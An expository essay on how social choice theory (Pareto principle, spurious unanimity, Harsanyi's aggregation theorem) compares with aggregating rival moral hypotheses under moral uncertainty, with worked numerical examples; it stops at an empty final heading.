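# Aggregating people and aggregating hypotheses about one agent's values

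## Two aggregation problems with the same form

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is valuable or right, rather than about what will happen. An agent can know every fact relevant to a decision and still be morally uncertain about it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government considering a carbon tax that would make people alive today poorer and people in the future better off. The members of the government know all the facts about these effects, but they do not know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of present people, so they do not know whether to pass the tax.

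The problem becomes a different one if each minister is certain how much future people matter, but the ministers disagree. The government still has to get from several conflicting rankings of its options to one decision. Problems of this kind belong to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences into a ranking for the group.

An agent uncertain about its values has several candidate accounts of value, and a divided society has several members. Both need a rule that combines many evaluations into one, and the rules often look formally identical. The study of moral uncertainty is young, so philosophers have borrowed from social choice theory, which is well developed. The same formula can be applied to both problems, but the argument for it may depend on there being people involved, in which case the argument does not carry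 over to moral uncertainty.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and scales

A *hypothesis*, which the philosophical papers usually call a "theory", is a value function that may be the correct account of one agent's values. The agent's *credence* in a hypothesis is the probability she gives it. MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), on which much of the later book draws, assumes a finite set of mutually exclusive hypotheses that together cover everything the agent considers possible, so her credences sum to one. Real people rarely have credences this precise, but MacAskill and his co-authors say that their argument does not depend on the exact numbers.

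*Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to one hypothesis, once everything relevant is taken into account. The term applies to any kind of ethics. If the hypothesis is utilitarian, an option's choiceworthiness may simply increase with the total wellbeing it produces. If the hypothesis includes rights, an option that violates one can have low choiceworthiness even if it makes people happier overall.

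How much the scores mean depends on the scale. Take a hypothesis on which four options score 10, 6, 5 and 0. If the hypothesis is *ordinal*, it only ranks the options, so any other numbers in the same order would represent it equally well, including the squares 100, 36, 25 and 0. If the hypothesis is *interval-scale*, the relative sizes of the gaps matter too. The step from 6 to 10 is four times the step from 5 to 6, and any relabelling has to keep that ratio. Doubling each score and adding 3 keeps it, since the steps become 8 and 2, but squaring changes it, since the steps become 64 and 11. In general, if v represents an interval-scale hypothesis, then so does kv + c for any positive k and any c, and no other function does.

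Such gaps are usually derived from attitudes to risk. If a hypothesis ranks gambles as well as sure things, and its ranking satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's consistency conditions for rational choice, then interval-scale numbers can represent the ranking. For a utilitarian who maximises expected wellbeing, saving one person for certain may be as good as an even chance of saving two others or nobody, in which case the gap between saving two and saving one equals the gap between saving one and saving none. Not every moral view allows such comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics is plausibly ordinal. On their reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger.

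A further difficulty is that even interval-scale functions each have their own arbitrary unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) illustrate this with drinks in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, but their utility functions don't settle whether her preference is twice as strong as his. Saying that it is would be an *interpersonal comparison*. An *intertheoretic comparison* is the corresponding judgment about hypotheses. For example, utilitarianism requires killing one person to save fifty, a rights-based view forbids it, and someone unsure between them may want to know under which view more is at stake. The three authors call the two problems formally analogous.

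### From people to hypotheses

The version of social choice theory most relevant to this comparison comes from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Its central concept is the *social welfare functional*, a rule that takes one utility function for each person and returns a single social utility function, which ranks the possible states of the society. Utilitarianism is one such rule, and it ranks states by the total of people's utilities. Maximin is another, and it ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person. Utilitarianism requires comparing one person's gains and losses in utility with another's, while maximin requires comparing people's utility levels.

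MacAskill and colleagues translate this framework into the language of moral uncertainty as follows.

| Social choice theory | Moral uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Moral theories (hypotheses) |
| Individual utility | Choiceworthiness function |
| Social welfare functional | Theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty |
| Utilitarianism | Maximise expected choiceworthiness |

Most of this is a dictionary. The pairing of utilitarianism with expected choiceworthiness is more ambitious, since it matches one particular answer with another. *Expected choiceworthiness* is the average of an option's choiceworthiness over the hypotheses, weighted by credence. With credences p₁ to pₙ and choiceworthiness functions v₁ to vₙ, the expected choiceworthiness of an option X is

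EC(X) = p₁v₁(X) + p₂v₂(X) + … + pₙvₙ(X).

The utilitarian sum for people with utility functions u₁ to uₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ is

W(X) = w₁u₁(X) + w₂u₂(X) + … + wₙuₙ(X).

These two expressions differ only in notation. Ordinary utilitarianism weights everyone equally, so expected choiceworthiness is closer to weighted utilitarianism, as the book says.

The translation is attractive because social choice theorists have, since 1970, worked out which functionals satisfy which conditions when utilities are ordinal or interval-scale, and when comparisons between people are possible or impossible. Voting theory is, very roughly, the part of the subject in which utilities are ordinal and can't be compared across people. An agent whose hypotheses only rank her options, with no common unit, seems to be in much the same position as an official with ranked ballots to count. The book mentions two differences,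 that the agent may have unequal credences in her hypotheses and that some hypotheses may be ordinal while others are interval-scale, and treats both as things a suitable rule can accommodate.

MacAskill and colleagues also think the two problems are alike in a more intuitive way, because each is a search for the best compromise among competing views. This is less convincing than the formal point, because each minister in a compromise gets something and gives something up, while a hypothesis neither gains nor loses when the agent acts against it.

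### How the comparison arose

Catholic theologians argued about how to act under moral doubt long before social choice theory existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a seventeenth-century dispute between Jansenists, who held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, and more permissive Jesuits. The first article in the modern debate appears to be one by the philosopher Ted Lockhart from 1977, and little followed for two decades.

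Several early contributors thought the subject could not go far. James Hudson argued in 1989 that the agent cannot compare units of value across moral theories, so she has no way to hedge between them. In 1996, Edward Gracely concluded from the same premise that she should act on the theory most likely to be right. Economists had long puzzled over the same obstacle under the name of interpersonal comparisons, though the passages MacAskill later quoted from Hudson and Gracely do not mention voters or societies.

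Lockhart's 2000 book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, brought the topic much wider attention. Lockhart proposed that, in any given choice, the theories' best available options should count as equally right as one another, and so should their worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that this is the analogue of the "zero-one" rule for people in economics, which sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Sen had already doubted in 1970 that the zero-one rule was especially fair.

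MacAskill turned the resemblance into a method. In his 2014 thesis he argued that the right way to decide might vary with the information the hypotheses provide, a possibility he thought the pessimists had overlooked. The agent can take expectations when choiceworthiness is interval-scale and comparable, and can otherwise look to voting theory for a substitute. An article in *Mind* followed in 2016, and most of the third chapter of the 2020 book comes from it. Two other philosophers had already drawn similar analogies for different purposes. In 2010 Rachael Briggs treated an agent's future selves as the voters, and in 2011 Samir Okasha applied the analogy to the several values by which scientists judge a theory.

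Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should guide action in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Weatherson objects that an agent who acts on her moral credences makes a fetish of rightness as such, and Elizabeth Harman objects that moral ignorance would then become an excuse. Hedden tentatively takes the same side in *Does MITE Make Right?*, after arguing that there is no principled way to compare stakes across moral theories without first assuming many verdicts about what uncertain agents ought to do.

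### One set of numbers, two readings

An example with four options and two columns of scores, H1 and H2, shows how far the arithmetic of the two problems agrees. We assume both columns are interval-scale and share a unit, so adding across them makes sense.

| Option | H1 | H2 | Sum with equal weights | Expectation with credences 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
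| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If the columns represent two people who count equally, C has the highest utilitarian sum, with 12 against 10 for each of the others. If they represent two hypotheses about what one agent should value, with a credence of 0.7 in H1 and 0.3 in H2, A has the highest expected choiceworthiness, with 7 against 6 for C.

The winner changes only because the weights differ. If the agent were evenly split between the hypotheses, the expectations would be 5, 5, 6 and 5, and she too would choose C. If a society gave the first person a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, it would choose A. When the credence in H1 is p, the expectations are 10p for A, 10(1 − p) for B and always 6 for C. So A is best when p is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C in between. The same thresholds hold for people with weights p and 1 − p. A credence of 0.7 would be justified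 by the arguments and evidence for H1, but giving one of two people a weight of 0.7 would need a quite different defence.

One can regard H1 and H2 as two *states of the world* rather than as members of a small society. In decision theory, a state of the world is a way things might be that settles how each option turns out. MacAskill supports this reading with two medical cases, the first adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Susan, thinks her patient is equally likely to have condition X or condition Y. One drug will cure him completely if he has X and kill him if he has Y, and a second drug does the reverse. A third will almost cure him either way. If a complete cure scores 100, death 0 and a near cure 99, the drugs' expected scores are 50, 50 and 99, and giving anything but the third would be reckless. No one would call this choice a fair settlement between X and Y, because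 they are possibilities, only one of which is actual.

In the second case, Susan knows all the medical facts. She has one vial of a drug to treat a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. If she splits the vial, the patient recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees recover partly. Splitting scores 99 out of a possible 100 if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, and 199 out of a possible 200 if it counts fully. It is never more than one point below the best option, whereas each of the other options risks a serious wrong. MacAskill claims that splitting the vial is right for the same reason that the third drug was right, even though the uncertainty is now about value.

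The formula that Hedden criticises makes the parallel explicit by performing the same operation twice. (The acronym in his title stands for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", his name for the rule that others call maximising expected choiceworthiness.) The formula first averages the value of an action's possible outcomes within each moral theory, weighting each outcome by its probability given the action. It then averages the results across the theories, weighting each theory by its probability. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes the rule as handling moral uncertainty the way expected value theory handles uncertainty about descriptive facts, and notes that it inherits that theory's problem of letting very improbable possibilities with enormous stakes dominate decisions.

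MacAskill and colleagues use both pictures, at different stages. They argue for maximising expected choiceworthiness by comparing moral uncertainty to empirical uncertainty. They treat the hypotheses as a society only later, when some hypotheses are merely ordinal or share no unit, so no expectation can be calculated. An objection to how utilitarianism treats people is therefore not by itself a reason to give up expected choiceworthiness, though the correspondence table may suggest otherwise.

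The two interpretations also differ in what happens if A is chosen. If the columns are people, one person gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they are hypotheses, A is worth either 10 or 0, depending on which hypothesis is correct, and the credences give the probability of each.

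## Statewise dominance and the Pareto principle

Comparing C with D in the table requires neither weights nor credences, because C scores 6 in both columns and D scores 5 in both. If the columns are two people, C is better for each of them, so it ranks above D by the *Pareto principle*. If the columns are two hypotheses, C is better whichever one is correct, so it ranks above D by *statewise dominance*.

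For people with utility functions u₁ to uₙ, the Pareto principle is:

If uᵢ(X) ≥ uᵢ(Y) for every person i, and uᵢ(X) > uᵢ(Y) for at least one person, then X is better overall than Y.

For hypotheses with choiceworthiness functions v₁ to vₙ and credences p₁ to pₙ, statewise dominance is almost the same sentence:

If vᵢ(X) ≥ vᵢ(Y) for every hypothesis i with pᵢ > 0, and vᵢ(X) > vᵢ(Y) for at least one of them, then X is a better choice than Y.

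A weak Pareto principle applies only if every person strictly prefers X. All of these conditions use only the order of the options within each column, so they work for ordinal hypotheses and need no interpersonal or intertheoretic comparisons. They also rank very few pairs of options. In the table, they rank only C over D, because in every other pair each option is ahead in one column.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness always respects dominance. The expected choiceworthiness of X minus that of Y is the sum of the terms pᵢ(vᵢ(X) − vᵢ(Y)), and if X dominates Y, none of these terms is negative and at least one is positive. The utilitarian sum respects Pareto for the same reason, provided everyone's weight is positive. Gracely's rule of acting on the most probable theory does not respect dominance. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, gives the example of two theories with credences of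 0.6 and 0.4. If two options are equally good on the first theory and one is better on the second, the rule treats them as equal, although choosing the better one could not possibly be a mistake. (Some other rules respect dominance in every single choice and still violate it over a sequence of choices.)

### What supports each principle

The usual case for the Pareto principle appeals either to people's consent or to their good. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, finds a gap in both arguments. According to the argument from consent, whatever citizens decide unanimously should happen. But people can vote unanimously, for strategic reasons, for a candidate whom some of them like least, so a unanimous decision need not reflect a unanimous preference. The appeal to people's good is more promising, because giving everyone more welfare is a serious reason to choose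 an option. But a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though she would be better off if she stopped. So an option that everyone prefers may not be better for everyone.

Dominance doesn't rely on consent or welfare, so it doesn't matter that hypotheses can't consent and have no welfare. The agent knows that either H1 or H2 is correct and that C is better than D in either case, so she knows that C is better than D.

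In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski defends the principle that if an agent knows for certain that she ought to do something in light of all the facts, including the moral ones, then she also ought to do it in light of her uncertainty. He restricts the principle to definite acts, because an agent may know that she ought to do one of two things without knowing which. Susan's medical case shows why the restriction is needed. She knows that one of the first two drugs is the best to give, yet she should give the third.

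Someone can therefore reject the Pareto principle, for instance because people's preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them, and still accept statewise dominance.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The two principles differ more when the facts are also uncertain. Economists then distinguish an *ex ante* Pareto principle, which applies to people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, from an *ex post* one, which applies to the outcomes.

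Suppose a bet moves 10 units of utility from Ben to Ann if event E happens, and 10 from Ann to Ben if it doesn't. Ann gives E a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1. Each of them expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the ex ante principle ranks the bet above no bet. But their gains add up to zero whether or not E happens. If entering the bet also took 1 unit of utility from each of them, each would still expect to gain 7, although together they would be certain to lose 2.

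Mongin calls this kind of agreement, in which people have the same preference but conflicting reasons for it, *spurious unanimity*. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-modernising neighbour. Some of the poor country's inhabitants dislike the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to end that way of life. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

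Such cases are easy to construct. Take two consequences, c and c′, and suppose that the first person prefers c and the second prefers c′. Suppose also that the first person thinks E more likely than not, and the second thinks it less likely than not. Act *a* leads to c if E happens and to c′ otherwise, while act *b* does the reverse. For each person, the expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* is

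(P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′)).

Both factors are positive for the first person and negative for the second, so the product is positive for both and they agree on *a*. Neither has to be irrational, and they don't have to disagree much in general. Mongin shows that in Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability, the standard one in economics, any difference between two people's probabilities is enough, because we can divide events finely enough to find one on which they disagree strongly.

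Mongin then argues that unanimity of this kind does not bind a social observer, someone who ranks the options on society's behalf. She needs a reason for her ranking, and the bare fact that people prefer one option is not a reason. She can take reasons only from the people, but in the bridge case their reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle gives her no way to arbitrate between them. So she is free to rank the options either way.

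Ann and Ben are adults, so it seems right that they may bet if they like. That is a reason to let them bet, but not to think the bet makes things better. An official deciding whether to arrange the bet, fee included, would know that it leaves them with less in total.

A formal result also underlies the problem. Suppose that everyone, including the observer, maximises expected utility with their own probabilities. Mongin reports that, if people's probabilities and utilities are diverse enough, the observer cannot satisfy the strong version of the ex ante Pareto principle, and can satisfy the weak version only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities as her own. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that the conflict between the ex ante and ex post approaches disappears if everyone uses the same probabilities. The economist John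 Harsanyi used the Pareto principle in this setting to argue for a weighted utilitarian sum.

A natural repair is to respect unanimity only where people's probabilities agree. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2016) separate uncertainty into an objective source, on which everyone has the same probabilities, and a subjective one, on which they may differ. Their preferred rule respects people's unanimous preferences once the subjective uncertainty is resolved. If the uncertainty about E is subjective, this rule does not support Ann and Ben's bet.

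### The same bet for one agent

Now one agent faces the bet. On H1, the bet is worth +10 if E happens and −10 if it does not, and on H2 these values are reversed. The agent thinks E is 90% likely if H1 is correct and 10% likely if H2 is correct, so the bet's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8 given either hypothesis, the same value Ann and Ben each expected. With a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, she has the following probabilities.

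| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| H1 is correct | +10, with probability 0.45 | −10, with probability 0.05 |
| H2 is correct | −10, with probability 0.05 | +10, with probability 0.45 |

The bet has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, so its overall expectation is also +8. It would be +8 with any other credences in H1 and H2, because the bet's expectation is +8 under each hypothesis.

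She should take the bet. For Ann and Ben, 0.9 and 0.1 were conflicting estimates of a single probability, that of E. If an observer gives E the probability q, Ann's expected gain is 20q − 10 and Ben's is 10 − 20q. These sum to zero, so no value of q makes both positive. For the single agent, 0.9 is the probability of E if H1 is correct, and 0.1 is its probability if H2 is correct. Both come from one joint distribution, the four probabilities in the table, and are consistent with her overall probability of 0.5 for E.

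Riedener makes a similar point. He imagines two people who each own £100 and bet it on tomorrow's weather, one certain of rain and the other certain of snow. Something is wrong with their agreement to bet, because at least one of them has false beliefs. He accepts that an option's outcomes may have different probabilities on different theories of value, but the theories do not have beliefs about the weather. The probabilities are part of the option's description.

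Another of Mongin's examples does not apply to hypotheses for the same reason. Two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn that contains very few white balls, say one in a hundred, and each sees only their own. An observer asks both how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball answers 1%, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 1%, any average of their answers is 1%, but the observer should infer that both drew white balls and that the number is certainly even. The unanimous answer is wrong because each person has information that the other lacks. Hypotheses have no private information, so an agent cannot make this kind of inference from their agreement.

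The bet does have a 10% chance of turning out badly. So it is important to separate two tests that are easy to run together:

- *Agreement in expectation*: given each hypothesis, the option has at least as high an expected value as the alternative, and given some hypothesis a higher one.
- *Dominance in every combination*: the option is at least as good for every combination of hypothesis and fact that has positive probability, and better for some combination.

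The bet passes the first test, since its expected value is +8 against 0 on both hypotheses, but fails the second, because it loses 10 if H1 is correct and E does not happen. Only an option that passes the second test is certain to be no worse. Agreement in expectation strongly supports an option, but relying on it assumes that the agent should go by expected values within each hypothesis.

### Demanding monotonicity in two dimensions

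The table for the bet is a grid, with hypotheses as rows and facts as columns. Many decisions have this form. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2024), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, study grids whose rows and columns can represent states of the world, points in time, people or anything else. They ask what follows from accepting monotonicity for both rows and columns. *Row monotonicity* requires that replacing a row with a better one improves the whole grid, and that whether a row is better doesn't depend on the other rows. *Column monotonicity* requires the same of columns.

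Each condition looks harmless, but together they are very strong. Suppose that a ranking of grids is complete, transitive and continuous, and that raising any single cell improves the grid. If the ranking also satisfies row and column monotonicity, it must be additive. That is, there are increasing functions Vᵢⱼ, one for each cell, such that the ranking goes by the total

Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ),

where xᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j. The three authors trace this theorem to a 1948 result by Nataf. It means that what one cell contributes can't depend on what is in any other cell, even though neither condition mentions single cells interacting. Someone who wants such interactions has to give up monotonicity in at least one direction.

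An example by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, which Riedener discusses, compares 20 units for each of two people with a coin toss that gives 31 to one of them and 10 to the other. The toss is worth 20.5 to each in expectation, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But an egalitarian may think that 20 each is better than 31 and 10, and if so she prefers the safe option however the coin lands. If the rows are the two ways the coin can land and the columns are the people, row monotonicity favours the safe option and column monotonicity favours the toss, so she can't accept both principles.

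Riedener doubts that the example has any force for hypotheses. Suppose the coin decides whether an option is worth 31 on H1 and 10 on H2 or the reverse, while a safe option is worth 20 on both. After the coin lands there is no inequality to regret, because only one of the hypotheses is correct and nobody receives the other number. The only plausible reason he finds to prefer the safe option is risk aversion, and some forms of risk aversion are compatible with respecting the hypotheses' agreement. One incompatible form applies a function such as the square root to every possible outcome before averaging. The average of √31 and √10 is about 4.37, and √20 is about 4.47, so the safe option ranks higher.

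But suppose the agent is certain of H1, and H1 ranks an even chance of 31 or 10 above a sure 20. The square-root rule still tells her to take the 20, which she is certain is worse. Riedener finds this very implausible, and it does seem to defeat the purpose of consulting H1. The theorem alone does not rule out the square-root rule, since that rule is additive too. The rule is excluded by the further requirement that the agent rank each row as the hypothesis for that row ranks it.

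In a second version of the theorem, if the ranking of rows is the same in every row and the ranking of columns is the same in every column, then each cell's weight has to be a row weight times a column weight. In the agent's bet, this would treat hypotheses and facts as independent and give each cell a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, because what the agent believes about E depends on which hypothesis is correct, so only the first version of the theorem fits the bet.

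### When the facts depend on the hypothesis

Podgorski argues that this dependence is more common than it looks. It may seem an artificial feature of the bet, since we would learn nothing about, say, economic growth by learning that utilitarianism is true. But he imagines a friend, Ulrikke, who is wiser than he is and volunteers every Saturday for what she judges to be the worthiest cause. He doesn't know which cause she has chosen. If he learned that the worthiest cause was relieving poverty, he would expect to find her at the homeless shelter, and if he learned that it was the proletarian revolution, he would expect to find her plotting with the local communists.

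In Podgorski's main example, an angel brings Heloise a box. The angel, who is honest and knows what is good, tells her that opening the box will have a very good result. Heloise knows from a squeal inside that the box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She is evenly split between two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are reversed. Leaving the box closed is worth 0.

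She should obviously open the box, because the angel would have brought an azzip only if Theory A were correct, and a buzzip only if Theory B were. But suppose she evaluates the box under each theory using her overall probabilities for its contents, which are 0.5 each. The expected value of opening it is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on both theories, so both appear to imply that she should leave it closed. If a devil brought the box instead, and promised that opening it would be very bad, her overall probabilities would be the same, and so would the calculation. Any method that uses only these probabilities and her credences in the theories must give the same answer for both visitors.

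The mistake is that Hedden's formula uses each outcome's probability given only the action. Podgorski instead evaluates each theory's part of the decision using the outcome's probability given both the action and that theory. Given Theory A, the angel's box certainly contains an azzip, so opening it is worth +1, and given Theory B it certainly contains a buzzip, which is also worth +1. Opening the devil's box is worth −2 under either theory. When facts and hypotheses are independent, the two formulas give the same results.

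Podgorski presents the angel's case as a problem for a dominance principle, and it is one for the principle that an agent should do whatever every theory recommends given her overall beliefs about the facts. But the case is consistent with the principle that she should choose an option that is better in every combination of theory and facts. Only two combinations have positive probability in this case, Theory A with an azzip and Theory B with a buzzip, and opening the box is better in both.

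Ann and Ben agreed on their bet only because they assigned different probabilities to E, and with any shared probability they would no longer agree. Heloise's theories, by contrast, wrongly appear to agree because she uses the same probabilities under both. Requiring shared probabilities for the facts makes sense for people, who live in one world and disagree about it, but is wrong for hypotheses, since the world may well differ depending on which hypothesis is correct.

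### Acts that change how likely a hypothesis is

Dominance reasoning can also fail if the agent's choice affects which hypothesis is correct. This is unlikely for fundamental moral theories, since no one's actions make utilitarianism true. But the hypotheses may be about the agent's own values, and her choices can change what she values.

Suppose someone is offered a demanding job. On H1 she is easily contented, and on H2 she is ambitious and hard to satisfy. Declining is worth 10 on H1 and 2 on H2. The job pays a little better, so accepting is worth 11 on H1 and 3 on H2. Dominance appears to favour accepting, which is 1 unit better on both hypotheses. However, the job would probably make her ambitious. The probability of H1 is 0.9 if she declines but only 0.2 if she accepts. The expected value is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 for declining and 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.6 for accepting. If she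 judges her life by the values she will end up with, she has good reason to decline.

So dominance requires that the options do not influence which possibility is true. Podgorski's formula relies on the same condition, because it weights each theory by the same credence whatever the agent does. At least for many decision theorists, an option does not count as influencing which possibility is true if it only provides evidence about it. If accepting the job only revealed that she had been ambitious all along, declining it would not make her any more contented, and accepting would still be the better choice. When aggregating people, the nearest counterpart to such influence is an act that changes who will exist, and the Pareto principle as stated assumes a fixed population.

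### Different credences for different options

In the job example, each option has its own probabilities for the hypotheses, and there is a causal reason for this. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) allow it without a causal reason and find that the weak Pareto principle fails. They study how an AI system should combine the moral theories that people in a society endorse. Their framework uses each theory's share of support as its credence, which the system then adjusts to the context. The adjustment can differ between actions, so each action gets its own credence function.

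In one example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either the insulin in the left room, which many diabetics may need, or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot uses two theories to evaluate its options. Under act utilitarianism, it judges each action by its consequences. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences only where it doesn't. The left room scores higher on both theories, with 1 against 0 on act utilitarianism and 4 against 3 on two-level utilitarianism.

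The initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in the two-level theory. The robot has little computing power, so its predictions of consequences are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever the theory depends on such predictions, then rescale so that the credences for each room sum to one. For the left room, both theories depend on predictions, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the robot can apply the two-level theory using a simple rule about saving lives, so that theory keeps its full weight and the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87. The left room then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot goes to the right room, even though the left room scores higher under each theory.

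This could not happen if the robot used the same credences for both rooms. The left room is 1 point better on each theory, so its total would be 1 point higher with any credences. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 the totals are 2.2 and 1.2, and with 0.13 and 0.87 they are 3.61 and 2.61.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the result holds whenever there are two theories such that the worse option on one scores higher than the better option on the other. In the example, the right room's 3 on the two-level theory is higher than the left room's 1 on act utilitarianism. If the context can shift credences freely, it can put nearly all the weight for each room on whichever theory produces the reversal.

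They don't regard this as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. At Berkeley, they say, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates.

The comparison is not convincing if the numbers are credences in the ordinary sense. Men and women applied to different departments, so there was a good reason to weight the departments differently for each group. But the probability that act utilitarianism is correct can't be 0.6 when the robot thinks about the left room and 0.13 when it thinks about the right one, unless going to a room changes which theory is correct. The robot's limited computing power makes it less sure whether the blockade will last. This is uncertainty about a fact, so it belongs in the probabilities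 of the outcomes given each theory, where Podgorski puts it. Including it there might lower the left room's score, perhaps by enough that the theories no longer agree, and the robot could then go to the right room without violating dominance.

Szabo and Modgil may instead intend the adjusted numbers to measure how much to trust each theory's advice about each option. They do not claim that agents ought to use their particular adjustments, and such weights might vary between options. But two actions that score the same on every theory could then receive different totals, and the robot would prefer one of them even though no theory gives it a reason to.

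## Harsanyi's theorem for people and its counterpart for hypotheses

In the table of four options, the Pareto principle ranked only C above D. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that the principle implies far more when the options include gambles. If each person's preferences about gambles satisfy the vNM axioms, and society's ranking does too, society respects unanimous preferences only if it ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Riedener has proved a counterpart for hypotheses, with expected choiceworthiness in place of the weighted sum.

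### The aggregation theorem

The vNM axioms apply to *prospects*, which are options described by the probabilities of their outcomes. For any prospects a, b and c, they require:

- *Completeness*: a is at least as good as b, or b is at least as good as a.
- *Transitivity*: if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
- *Independence*: if a is better than b, then a gamble that gives a with some probability and c otherwise is better than one that gives b with the same probability and c otherwise.
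- *Continuity*: if a is better than b, and b is better than c, then some gamble between a and c is better than b, and some other gamble between a and c is worse than b.

If a ranking satisfies all four, it orders options by the expected value of some utility function U. The only other functions whose expected values give the same ranking are those of the form kU + c, with k positive.

Harsanyi's theorem, as Mongin and Pivato state it, concerns n people with vNM utility functions U₁ to Uₙ and a social observer with a vNM utility function W. If the observer's ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, then there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every prospect p,

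W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

A small case shows why. Outcome X is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, Y is worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben, and Z is worth 0 to both. The observer sets W(Z) = 0 and W(X) = 1. Suppose she thinks Y is exactly as good as an even chance of X or Z, so W(Y) = 0.5. A fourth outcome, S, is worth 4 to each person. A lottery with a 40% chance of X, a 40% chance of Y and a 20% chance of Z is also worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to each of them in expectation. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between S and the lottery, so the observer has to be indifferent too. Her comparisons of X, Y and Z therefore determine W(S) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.1 for Ann and 0.05 for Ben gives the same value, since 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.6.

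The general proof works the same way. Each prospect has a list of expected utilities, one for each person. If two prospects have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so W must be the same for both. W therefore depends only on the list, so we can write it as F(u₁, …, uₙ). If we mix two prospects half and half, the list for the mixture lies halfway between their lists. The observer's utility for the mixture also lies halfway, because W is an expected utility too. The same reasoning applies to mixtures in any proportion, and the only functions F that satisfy this are weighted sums plus a constant.

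So far we have used only the part of the Pareto principle that concerns indifference, which allows zero or negative weights. The other part requires W to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Adding it lets us choose weights that are all positive.

### What the weights leave open

For given utility functions, the weights are unique only if the functions are algebraically independent. Roughly, this means that no one's utility function is a sum of multiples of other people's functions and a constant. If Ann and Ben had identical utility functions, for example, weights of 0.1 and 0.05 would produce the same ranking as weights of 0.075 each, because only the total would matter.

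Even unique weights don't show how much the observer cares about each person. If we double Ann's utility function, so that X is worth 20 to her, her weight falls to 0.05, the same as Ben's, though the observer's ranking has not changed at all. Harsanyi later proposed choosing everyone's units so that the weights come out equal. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. (Harsanyi also had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone.)

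The theorem also doesn't settle which ranking society should have. Another observer might think Y is as good as X, and a third might think it is only as good as a 10% chance of X. Both rankings would satisfy the axioms and the Pareto principle, but they would weight people's utilities differently. Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that each observer would use her own weights.

### The theorem for hypotheses

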